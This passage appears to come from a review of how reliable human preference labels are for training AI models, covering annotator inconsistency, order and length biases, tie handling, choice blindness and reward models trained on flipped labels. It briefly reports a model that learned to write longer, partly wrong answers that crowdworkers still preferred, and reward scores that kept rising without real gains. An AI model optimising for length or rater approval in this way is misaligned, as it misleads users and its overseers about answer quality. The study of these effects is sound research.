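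By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The researchers then narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 with exactly the same prompt, answer and AI model. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. They read each case and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

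In the most striking example of a non-attitude, one participant scored the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the labels. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The researchers report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

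### How well the evidence holds up

The 44 exact repeats can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers took them from pairs whose scores already differed by at least 15 points. Repeats with similar scores never entered the analysis, and the researchers acknowledge that they therefore can't estimate how common non-attitudes are. In 70 of the other PRISM pairs, the prompts matched but the answers differed, so a different score may have been justified.

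A robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs. PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote only about 18 messages each, so they are very unlikely to have written that many near-identical prompts. But they scored up to four answers at the start of each of 8,011 conversations, which would give up to about 48,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt. If the larger count consists mainly of these pairs, many of the "inconsistencies" are just cases where one answer was better than another. This may also explain the 56% median.

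Some of the 44 cases may not be repeats over time either. After the first exchange in a conversation, PRISM participants rated two answers from the same model together, and the two could be identical. One of the 44 is a reply to a thank-you message that mentions the user's investments, so its scores seem to come from a single point in one conversation. Different scores for identical answers on one screen may be a sign of carelessness, but they don't show that the person's opinion changed. The "Hello" scores are more likely to come from separate conversations. Even so, participants scored greetings from several models at the same time and continued with the model they scored highest, so the scores may partly reflect how each greeting compared with the others.

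The classification also depends on the researchers' assumptions. They labelled all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the inconsistency. A participant may instead have moved the slider carelessly, which the scores alone cannot rule out.

The PluriHarms rate comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of these pairs differ in meaning. In one, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps about pupils. Nearly half the annotators scored the second more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected, yet these gaps are included in the 36% as inconsistencies. Across the four pairs, 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies were gaps of this kind.

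The other three pairs provide better evidence. The researchers judged the prompts in each pair to be equivalent, but an annotator's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. Some of this may be a reasonable response to wording. The two reactor prompts had average scores of 80 and 65, perhaps because one mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximizing power. But a shared reaction to wording can't explain the scores for the two prompts about reverse-engineering an app, which had almost equal averages even though 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart.

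Where scores fall on the scale also affects how much they can vary. The pair of prompts with the fewest large gaps asked about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, and both had an average score of 6. A person who gives one prompt a 6 can score the other at most 6 points lower.

The same problem weakens the claim that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. For that analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of a person's scores for prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance they would expect for a random set of prompts, and treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. But Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from harmless to harmful, so an annotator who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones will also have a higher ratio.

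Strictness can also lower the ratio. Suppose a lenient annotator gives five prompts on one theme scores of 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, and gives five milder prompts on other themes 0, 0, 5, 10 and 15. A stricter annotator scores every prompt 40 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. Three of the prompts on the theme then get the maximum score, and the stricter annotator's ratio is about half as large. Strict annotators can therefore look more consistent without being more careful.

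The 18.6% figure probably overstates the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. In simulations with panels of five, the majority verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 prompts when they used only the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the 18.6% comes from. The 13.2-point difference is also between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

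PluriHarms is also unusually sensitive to such changes. It was designed to draw 64% of its prompts from the middle of its harm range, where a small shift can move a score across the 50-point line between harmless and harmful. Fewer verdicts would probably flip in a dataset with more clear-cut prompts. A flipped verdict also doesn't show which group of annotators was right.

### Objections and replies

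Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that better statistical models could correct for the noise, for instance by estimating how reliable each annotator is. They reply that the four types need different treatment. If a person chooses answer A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference. A random score for a greeting contains no preference to recover, and a score that depends on wording could teach the model to respond to the wording. They add that inconsistency tends towards permissive judgments, but this point is weak if strictness produces the pattern.

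The researchers also answer the objection that errors average out in large datasets, correctly noting that systematic errors do not. It is unclear how much of the inconsistency is systematic. The researchers leave open how common the inconsistency is, how it affects trained models, and whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

The researchers argue that the inconsistencies reflect missing preferences rather than inattention, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and because they vary with wording and content. But someone who passes an attention check may still not pay attention to every item, and the researchers themselves attribute some of the 44 cases to careless reading.

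Their reply on cost is more convincing. They suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. This would identify the least consistent annotators and, unlike a search for accidental repeats, would also count consistent answers. Estimating one person's consistency would require at least 15 to 20 repeats. The researchers also respond to the objection that developers may come to rely less on human feedback, arguing that it remains central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

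### Consistent individuals who disagree

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports all of its repeat ratings, which were planned in advance. Each of the eight annotators rated three pairs of responses a second time, at least 12 items after the first. No score changed by more than one point. Of the 24 repeat scores for each kind of similarity, 19 were identical for meaning, 18 for form and 16 for overall similarity.

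Annotators agreed with each other much less than they agreed with themselves. Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was 0.33 for meaning, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.61 for form, perhaps because headings and bullet points are easier to compare than ideas. Two annotators' scores for meaning were within one point in 81.5% of comparisons. Because each person's own scores were so stable, collecting a second rating from the same person would remove little of this disagreement.

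These results are closer to those of Ghafouri and colleagues than they first appear. One step on a five-point scale is a quarter of its range, or 25 points out of 100, so every one-step change would count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule. That gives inconsistency rates of 21% for meaning, 25% for form and 33% for overall similarity, compared with 29% for the equivalent PluriHarms prompts.

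The studies differ more clearly on large changes. None of the similarity scores changed by two steps, while 17% of the scores for equivalent PluriHarms prompts differed by more than 30 points. The similarity annotators saw the same responses again in the same session and may have remembered their scores. They had written definitions for every point on the scale and three worked examples, whereas the PluriHarms annotators had examples only for the two ends. There were only 24 repeats for each kind of similarity, so the true rate of two-step changes could still be as high as about one in eight.

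## Comparisons: agreement, repeatability and bias

An annotator comparing two answers forms an impression of each and reports which is better. A harsh annotator marks both answers down, so the harshness cancels out, but random errors in the two impressions don't. If these errors are independent and each has a variance of 1, the difference between the impressions has an error variance of 2.

### What a comparison removes and what it adds

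In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators judged aesthetic quality through both ratings and comparisons. Their average scores on a 1-to-5 scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons avoid these differences in how people use a scale, but the annotators still had different habits. Some never called a tie, while one did so for 25.7% of pairs. The share of pairs in which they chose option A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%. If the options were in random order, 70% would be a strong bias towards A.

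Position can decide a choice when the options do not otherwise differ. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a classic psychology experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) measured how order affects judgments of chatbot answers. Participants read or heard two answers in sequence, scored each on a slider from 1 to 100, and then chose a winner or a tie. In both text and speech, the second answer scored about 2.6 points higher because of its position. That is small compared with the median gap between the scores when participants named a winner, which was 34 points for text and 20 for speech. But when they called a tie, the average gap was only 3 to 4 points. An order effect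 of this size will therefore mostly change the outcome when the two answers would otherwise score almost the same.

Researchers usually randomize the order of the answers, which stops order bias from favouring one model but turns it into noise. Two annotators who both pick the later of two near-equal answers will disagree whenever they see the answers in opposite orders. Broukhim and colleagues recommend collecting scores because researchers can correct a score for order afterwards but cannot correct a single choice. With many choices, however, a developer who has recorded the order can add an order term to the Bradley-Terry model.

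*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of position bias in more than 40,000 comparisons. On a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), the average was −0.003. This is good evidence against a bias that all the annotators shared, but weaker evidence against bias in individuals, since those who lean towards the first answer can offset those who lean towards the second.

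A preference for length doesn't cancel out either, because it usually helps one answer more than the other. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that crowdworkers preferred the longer output 62% of the time, and outputs with lists 69% of the time. A model can learn to write longer answers from such data, though these rates alone don't prove a bias. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning on the crowdworkers' comparisons, the average answer had grown from 278 characters to 683. Before this training, the model answered "Who made Berlin?" with one sentence crediting the German people. Afterwards, it wrote a paragraph of history that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, the city's mayor. Crowdworkers nonetheless preferred the trained model's answers to those of a reference model 55% of the time, up from 44% before the training.

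Broukhim and colleagues found that extra length raised scores about 40% more in text than in speech. They suggest that listeners rely less on length because they cannot skim an answer or see at a glance how long it is.

### Near-equal answers and ties

Some projects force annotators to choose between two answers. Dubois and colleagues offered no tie option, although some of their pairs differed only in punctuation. Annotators could mark an answer as "slightly better", which they did about 18% of the time, and the researchers then treated these labels like any others. Forced choices explain only part of the disagreement in such data. If annotators tossed a coin whenever they chose "slightly better" and agreed on everything else, two of them would still agree on 82% to 91% of pairs, depending on how often they found the same pairs difficult. But the instructions asked annotators to use this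 option as little as possible, so more than 18% of the choices were probably close calls.

Wang and colleagues also offered no tie option. Annotators rated one answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and ties arose only when the average of their labels rounded to zero. The researchers left these ties out of reward model training.

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response brings back the differences in scale use that comparisons are supposed to remove. In the three parts of the dataset labelled by Scale AI's annotators, most ratings clustered around "better". In the part labelled by a second company, Translated, they clustered near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that Translated's prompts were easier and produced more evenly matched responses. If training was the cause, a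 developer who gives strong preferences more weight is partly weighting the data by how each company trained its annotators.

When annotators can call a tie, researchers have to decide how to count it. Suppose 100 people compare two models, and 40 prefer A, 30 prefer B and 30 call a tie. Model A's win rate is 57% if the researchers drop the ties, 55% if they count each as half a vote, and 40% if they count ties against A. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) tested these three methods on real preference data. Ties were most common where the models were closest, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the winning margin. Dropping ties therefore removes evidence that two models are similar and makes them look easier to separate. For nearly equal models, researchers needed thousands of judgments under all three methods. This fits the standard sample-size formula, which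 gives about 4,900 judgments for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52%.

Agreement rates also depend on how a study treats ties. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares two groups of annotators and counts a reversal only if both groups name a winner and the winners differ. If one group prefers A and the other calls a tie, the pair is not a reversal, but a study that treats ties as a third answer would count it as a disagreement.

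### Agreement rates from 2020 to 2026

The best-known agreement rates come from early work on chatbots and text summaries. Ouyang and colleagues reported rates for the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data and for a separate group who labelled none of it. More recently, three PhD students labelled 300 pairs of Chinese answers for *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

| Data | Who was compared | Agreement | Ties |
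|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries (2020), cited by Ouyang and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% | Rule not given with the rate |
| InstructGPT (2022), Ouyang and colleagues | Training annotators with each other | 72.6% | Rule not given with the rate |
| InstructGPT (2022), Ouyang and colleagues | Separate annotators with each other | 77.3% | Rule not given with the rate |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (2022), cited by Wu | Researchers with annotators | 63% | Rule not given with the rate |
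| AlpacaFarm (2023), Dubois and colleagues | One crowdworker with the majority of three others | 66% | No tie option |
| TaP (2025), Jin and colleagues | Three PhD students, two at a time | 77%, 79% and 80% | Tie offered as a third answer |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), Wang and colleagues | The three annotators who agreed most | Weighted kappa of 0.89 | No tie option |
| Anthropic's data again (2026), Wu | 50 crowdworkers with the original labels | 56.1% | No tie option |

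The AlpacaFarm rate is inflated relative to the others because it measures agreement with a majority vote, which contains less random error than one person's label. If all four crowdworkers were equally accurate and made independent errors, a 66% match with the majority would imply that two individuals agree about 62% of the time, which is very close to the rate for Anthropic's data.

InstructGPT's training annotators had passed a screening test, but members of a separate, unscreened group agreed with one another more often. The gap between the two agreement rates is larger than their combined margins of error (1.5 points for the training annotators and 1.3 for the separate group). Screening evidently didn't guarantee higher agreement, though the two groups may have labelled different outputs.

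The PhD students agreed more often than most earlier annotators, even though a third option gave them more ways to disagree. But they were an unusually similar group, all native Chinese speakers with research interests in computer science. The pairs they compared came from 65 models, the largest with several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, so many of the choices may have been easy. These rates therefore don't show that annotators have become more reliable since 2020.

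### What the HelpSteer3-Preference kappa measures

The kappa of 0.89 is the most impressive figure in the table and the hardest to interpret. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels for each pair from a pool of more than 6,400 people, many with relevant degrees or work experience. As in HelpSteer2, they kept only the three labels that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. They also dropped a pair if any annotator thought neither answer was valid.

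Such a filter can produce a high kappa even from random labels. If three annotators picked at random from the six labels (−3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3) and the researchers dropped every pair on which the labels differed by more than 2, they would lose 72% of the pairs, but the weighted kappa for the rest would be 0.83. The kappa is high because the filter removes large disagreements about the same pair but keeps the large differences between pairs labeled near −3 and pairs labeled near 3. The real labels were certainly not random, since reward models trained on them set records on two standard tests. But a kappa calculated after this filter doesn't measure how reliable the annotators were. The kappa before filtering, or the share of pairs that failed the filter, would be more informative.

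Kappa also depends on how spread out the labels are. The multilingual part of the dataset had the lowest kappa, 0.857, compared with 0.896 for general questions. Yet the average squared difference between two annotators, calculated backwards from the published spreads, was about 0.9 in both. Kappa was lower for the multilingual part because its labels were closer to zero, so chance alone would have produced less disagreement.

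### Text and speech

Broukhim and colleagues examined how reliability grows with the number of annotators, and whether people who hear two answers prefer the same one as people who read them. They took 100 prompts from the PRISM dataset, each with two chatbot answers, converted the answers to synthetic speech, and randomly assigned participants to read or hear them. After exclusions, 94 people remained, and each answer had about nine ratings in each format.

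The intraclass correlation for a single person's rating was 0.31 for speech and 0.24 for text, which is poor by the usual standards. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the ratings of three listeners or four readers is enough to reach 0.5, the usual threshold for "moderate" reliability. The average of about nine people's ratings had a reliability of 0.81 for speech and 0.74 for text, the latter just below the threshold for "good". Text would need about 13 raters to reach 0.80. The difference between speech and text was not statistically significant, so there is no firm evidence that listeners are more reliable than readers.

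These figures describe the slider scores that participants gave while comparing answers. For the choices themselves, Krippendorff's alpha with partial credit for near misses was 0.16 for speech and 0.22 for text. (A second version of alpha was close to zero, but it compared the labels A and B without allowing for the reversed order, so two people who preferred the same answer could appear to disagree.)

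The researchers then averaged the scores to find which answer listeners preferred and which readers preferred. These preferences matched for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. An ICC of 0.81 means that raters can separate 200 answers to many different prompts, but some of those prompts may have drawn better answers. Choosing between two answers to the same prompt is harder. On the prompts where an AI rater found the least difference between the answers, one person's scores picked the same winner as the full panel only about half the time, so two separate panels would disagree on some prompts.

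But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Switching from text to speech changed preferences more for some prompts than for others, and a statistical test found this variation too large to be chance. The winner changed for 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, and for 35% of the others. In their written reasons, listeners also mentioned the user and helpfulness more often, while readers more often mentioned detail. Agreement between the two groups rose when the researchers counted only prompts with a clear winner. A developer who trains a voice assistant on comparisons of written answers therefore risks using preferences that don't hold for speech, at least where the answers are close.

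### Repeating a comparison after three days

The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes from people who compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer drew on stored personal information about the participant and the other did not. The ten who returned after three days could not see their earlier choices. Their overall rate hides a difference between weak and strong preferences:

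| First answer | Same side three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Total | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The rate for slight preferences is not clearly above 50%, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 75%. Random answers would have matched less than half the time, though, because participants could also answer "about the same". The difference between slight and strong preferences is plausible but could be due to chance in a sample this small. The comparisons came from only ten people, so one or two inconsistent participants could have lowered the rates considerably.

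The researchers chose these pairs because personal information made a substantial difference to the answer, so the pairs were not typical of preference data. Participants seldom had to choose between near-identical answers, but they may still have found both equally good, or changed their minds about how personal an answer should be.

Because of the low repeat rate, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences. Meta similarly trained Llama 3 only on pairs with a clear winner. This gives cleaner labels, but the developer learns less about how well a model handles close decisions.

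### Secretly swapped choices

Wu tested whether people notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's data. After some choices, a new page showed only the chosen answer and asked for a reason. For each person, four of these pages instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned, and 39 of the 50 participants didn't object to any.

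In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. They then saw the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

The experiment is part of the research on "choice blindness". In the original study, people chose the more attractive of two faces and noticed only 13% of swaps as they happened. Wu interprets the new result as evidence that annotators form their preferences while answering, and that how the question is asked shapes those preferences.

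Failing to report a swap doesn't show that the first choice was arbitrary. To report a swap, participants had to remember which answer they had chosen, notice the change and decide to mention it. Someone can pick the better of two unfamiliar texts for good reasons and then forget which was which, especially when both cover the same subject and only one is still visible. Some participants may also have assumed that the website had made a mistake. In total, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had never objected to the trick described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

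The reasons they wrote are more revealing:

| What the reason described | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer now on the screen | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

Among the reasons that matched one answer and did not mention the swap, 62% described the answer that was no longer visible. These participants remembered some of what they had liked about their original choice. The exact percentages are uncertain because AI models did the initial sorting and two answers to one question often overlap. The 21% who described the swapped answer are better evidence for Wu's view, since they defended a choice they hadn't made. But people can invent a reason afterwards for a choice they would make again. Only repeating the comparison can show whether they would, and the three-day retest suggests that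 choices are partly stable.

The experiment also does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers and the developer records the first choice. The result is more worrying for projects that use written reasons to check labels, because a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the annotator had that reason when choosing.

### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

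Wu next trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. The main measure was the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers in a test set. Reversing 16% of the labels halved this gap for a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 33% halved it for a model with 2 billion.

Random errors should shrink the gap. If a quarter of the labels are reversed, 75% are right and 25% are wrong, so the difference between them falls from 100 percentage points to 50. The answers can still be ranked in the right order, which is why accuracy on the test pairs fell more slowly than the gap. With 10% of labels reversed, the small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points, which few developers would notice. With 30% reversed, it fell by 4.5 points. The model had started only about 17 points above chance, so it lost about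 a quarter of its advantage over guessing, although Wu calls accuracy "virtually unchanged".

Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption increased and vanished at 50%, where the labels contained no information. Even then, the corrupted model's scores for its chosen answers rose as it had more to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. A model trained on these random labels also tended to give longer answers higher scores (rank correlation 0.39).

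The percentages refer to errors added to data that already contained some. Wu estimates the original error rate at 10% to 15%, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators. That seems too low. If both groups were equally accurate and their errors were independent, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 25% of the time. If the annotators were wrong only 10% to 15% of the time, the researchers would have to be wrong about a third of the time.

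Wu also found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. This is a concern because people are least consistent on close pairs. But Wu reversed all of these pairs, and an annotator who guesses gets about half of them right, so ordinary uncertainty should do less damage than this test suggests.

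### Beliefs about the system

People comparing two behaviours may also consider what the system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one. An annotator who overestimates the car's skill may teach it to take a road it can't drive safely.

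To test whether such beliefs affect choices, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. The final analysis covered 46 people in each group.

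People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If you drew one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would have the more cautious preferences about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The result calls for caution because the researchers analysed only answers given with extreme confidence, and the videos may have affected which answers those were. A crash may also make people care more about safety without changing what they think the car can do. The written comments show that the crash group had a lower opinion of the car's driving, but not that this opinion caused their choices.

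The researchers argue that annotators should judge behaviour by what the system can realistically achieve after training. They simulated an agent that sometimes moved at random near a dangerous edge, and trained it on the preferences of simulated annotators with different beliefs about how often this happened. Preferences from annotators with correct beliefs produced the best agent at three of the four levels of randomness tested. The researchers therefore recommend telling annotators about a system's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour while they work. Repeating the comparisons would not expose a mistaken belief, because an annotator who still thinks the system performs perfectly will make the same choice again.

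## Ratings and comparisons of the same items

A few studies have collected both ratings and comparisons of the same items, which tests the two methods more fairly than agreement figures from separate projects do. Most find that comparisons put the items in a more consistent order, but the advantage often shrinks when you count the extra work comparisons take.

### When a choice beats a score

Scores for two answers contain more information than a choice between them, because the scores show which answer is higher but can't be worked out from the choice. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, and Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that this argument for scores assumes people make the same errors in both tasks. If people choose more accurately than they score, choices can produce better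 estimates.

In their model, each item has a true quality. An annotator who scores item A reports its quality plus a random error. An annotator who compares A with B perceives the difference in quality plus a random error, and picks A if the result is above zero:

score of A = quality of A + error, where the error has variance V(score)

A wins if quality of A − quality of B + error > 0, where the error has variance V(choice)

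The errors follow a normal distribution. The rule for choices is known as the Thurstone model, and it behaves much like the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose annotators make n judgments, spread evenly over d items or over all the pairs of those items. With scores, the expected squared error for each item is V(score) × d/n. With choices, the worst-case error of the best method lies between L × V(choice) × d/n and U × V(choice) × d/n. The constants L and U depend on the noise and on how far apart the items can be in quality. Because d/n appears in every expression, it cancels out:

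choices win if U × V(choice) < V(score)

scores win if L × V(choice) > V(score)

With enough judgments, the choice between ratings and comparisons therefore depends on how noisy each is, not on the size of the project. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers measure this noise in a small pilot, using items with known answers.

The two conditions leave a very wide range of cases undecided. With the constants from 2014, choices are certain to be better only if V(score) is at least 80 times V(choice), and scores are certain to be better only if V(score) is less than 1/5,000 of V(choice). In the simplest case, where there are many items of almost equal quality, a standard large-sample calculation gives a single threshold, with choices better if V(choice) is less than about 1.27 times V(score).

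If an annotator chose by silently scoring both items and picking the higher, V(choice) would be twice V(score), because the choice would include the errors in both scores. Choices would then have 57% more squared error than scores. For choices to have less error than scores, comparing the items has to remove at least 36% of the noise that would come from subtracting one score from the other.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

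Shah and colleagues used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs, to test whether people compare items more accurately than they score them. They recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly assigned them to scoring or comparing. They turned each worker's scores into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

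| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
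| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no right answers, so their "error" rates are the rates at which workers disagreed with one another. Scoring had a slightly lower error rate for taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's writing. Comparing had a lower rate in the other six tasks, but with about 50 workers in each version, gaps of two or three points may be due to chance.

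These error rates can be set against the 36% threshold. If every pair in a task were equally far apart, comparing would have removed about 62% of the noise for circles, 57% for piano notes, 28% for ages and 22% for distances. By this rough measure, only the circles and the notes clearly favour choices. (Spelling comes out almost exactly at 36%, but rounding in the error rates makes that figure meaningless.)

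Workers finished the comparison tasks in about half to three-quarters of the time they spent on the scoring tasks. But the comparison tasks presented the same questions in pairs, so workers probably gave fewer answers. If each question appeared in only one pair, each comparison took about as long as one score, or longer.

Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five workers at a time for three of the tasks. Comparisons gave lower squared errors than ratings for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and the errors were almost equal for spelling (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons also ranked the items better in all three tasks.

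The pooled result for distances is suspicious. The pooled scores had a rank correlation of 0.085 with the true distances, so they put only 54% of pairs in the right order, yet individual workers' scores were right for 80% of the pairs tested. In 2014, Shah and colleagues reported a 46% error rate for the individual scores, which fits the pooled result much better. The 2015 paper changed that error rate to 20% but kept the pooled result. The pooled result may rest on the older data, or a few wild guesses may have distorted the averages.

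Other evidence also suggests that people don't compare items by scoring each one in their heads. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) developed a statistical test that assumes almost nothing about how people choose. They used it to find a significant difference between direct comparisons and scores converted into comparisons. This difference doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

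### Best-worst scaling against a rating scale

Comparisons have a clearer advantage for items that are hard to place on a scale. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked crowdworkers how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Twenty people rated each term from −4 to 4. Workers also did best-worst scaling, picking the most positive and the most negative of four terms. Each method produced about 64,000 answers.

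Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula implies that raters would need to give about 2.6 times as many ratings to reach 0.98. The gap was widest with five or fewer answers per term, which is all many projects can afford. Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many answers as ratings did to reach 0.95.

But a best-worst answer takes more work than a rating, since the worker reads four terms and makes two decisions. When both methods were at 0.95, each term had received 10 ratings or appeared in 12 best-worst answers, so the methods were about equally efficient by the number of terms people had to read. Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the methods at equal numbers of answers and did not resolve the question of mental effort.

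The advantage was much larger for some kinds of phrase:

| Terms | Best-worst scaling | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with an adverb such as "very" | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Phrases with a modal verb such as "might" | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negative word such as "never" | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negative word, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

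The last group contains only 83 phrases, which are probably about equally positive, and that alone lowers reliability. But both methods used the same 83 phrases, and by the Spearman-Brown formula it would take about 18 times as many ratings to match the reliability of the comparisons. Reading four terms at a time explains only a small part of that difference. Raters also disagreed more about these phrases than about the full list, with a standard deviation of 1.17 points compared with 0.81. It may be hard to say whether "nothing wrong" is a 1 or a 3, but easy to see that it is less positive than "wonderful".

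Raters were not very consistent with themselves either. When they rated 180 of the terms a second time, 37% of the scores changed, by an average of 1.27 points. Scores changed more often when more time passed between the two ratings. The study has no matching figure for best-worst scaling.

### What the 60% disagreement consists of

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers disagreed for 59.4% of pairs. Thirteen people scored answers from a small language model, Alpaca-7B, on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared 500 pairs of the same answers and could call the two answers equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments for each type of feedback, then checked whether the two types gave the same result.

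The published counts show what happened in those pairs:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both channels picked the same winner | 27.3% |
| Both channels gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Only the ratings gave a tie | 27.5% |
| Only the comparisons gave a tie | 17.5% |
| The channels picked opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements were pairs that tied in either the ratings or the comparisons but not both, and these made up 45.0% of all pairs. The ratings and comparisons favored opposite items in only 14.2% of pairs. When neither showed a tie, they agreed 66% of the time.

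Ties are common with ratings partly because people used so little of the scale. About 80% of the answers scored above 4. Rounding may also have created some ties. In a separate analysis of agreement, the researchers rounded the average of three scores to a whole number, and if they did the same here, averages of 5.7 and 6.3 would count as equal.

Agreement of 66% is still modest, since coin tosses would agree half the time. But annotators who all make comparisons also disagree with one another. A fourth annotator's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Under the same scoring rule, ratings matched comparisons 63.1% of the time.

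The first figure compares one person with a panel and the second compares two panels, so they are not quite equivalent. If errors are independent and an individual matches a panel of three 62.7% of the time, two such panels would agree about 68% of the time. Switching from comparisons to ratings may therefore have lowered agreement by about five percentage points. Even that drop could reflect differences between the two groups of annotators, since nobody gave both ratings and comparisons.

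In a further test, Bansal and colleagues collected scores for both answers in a pair side by side and compared them with the scores the answers had received separately. The two sets of scores disagreed for 58% of 500 pairs. Disagreement was just as common as when one task asked for scores and the other for a choice, so the difference between scoring and choosing can't be the main cause.

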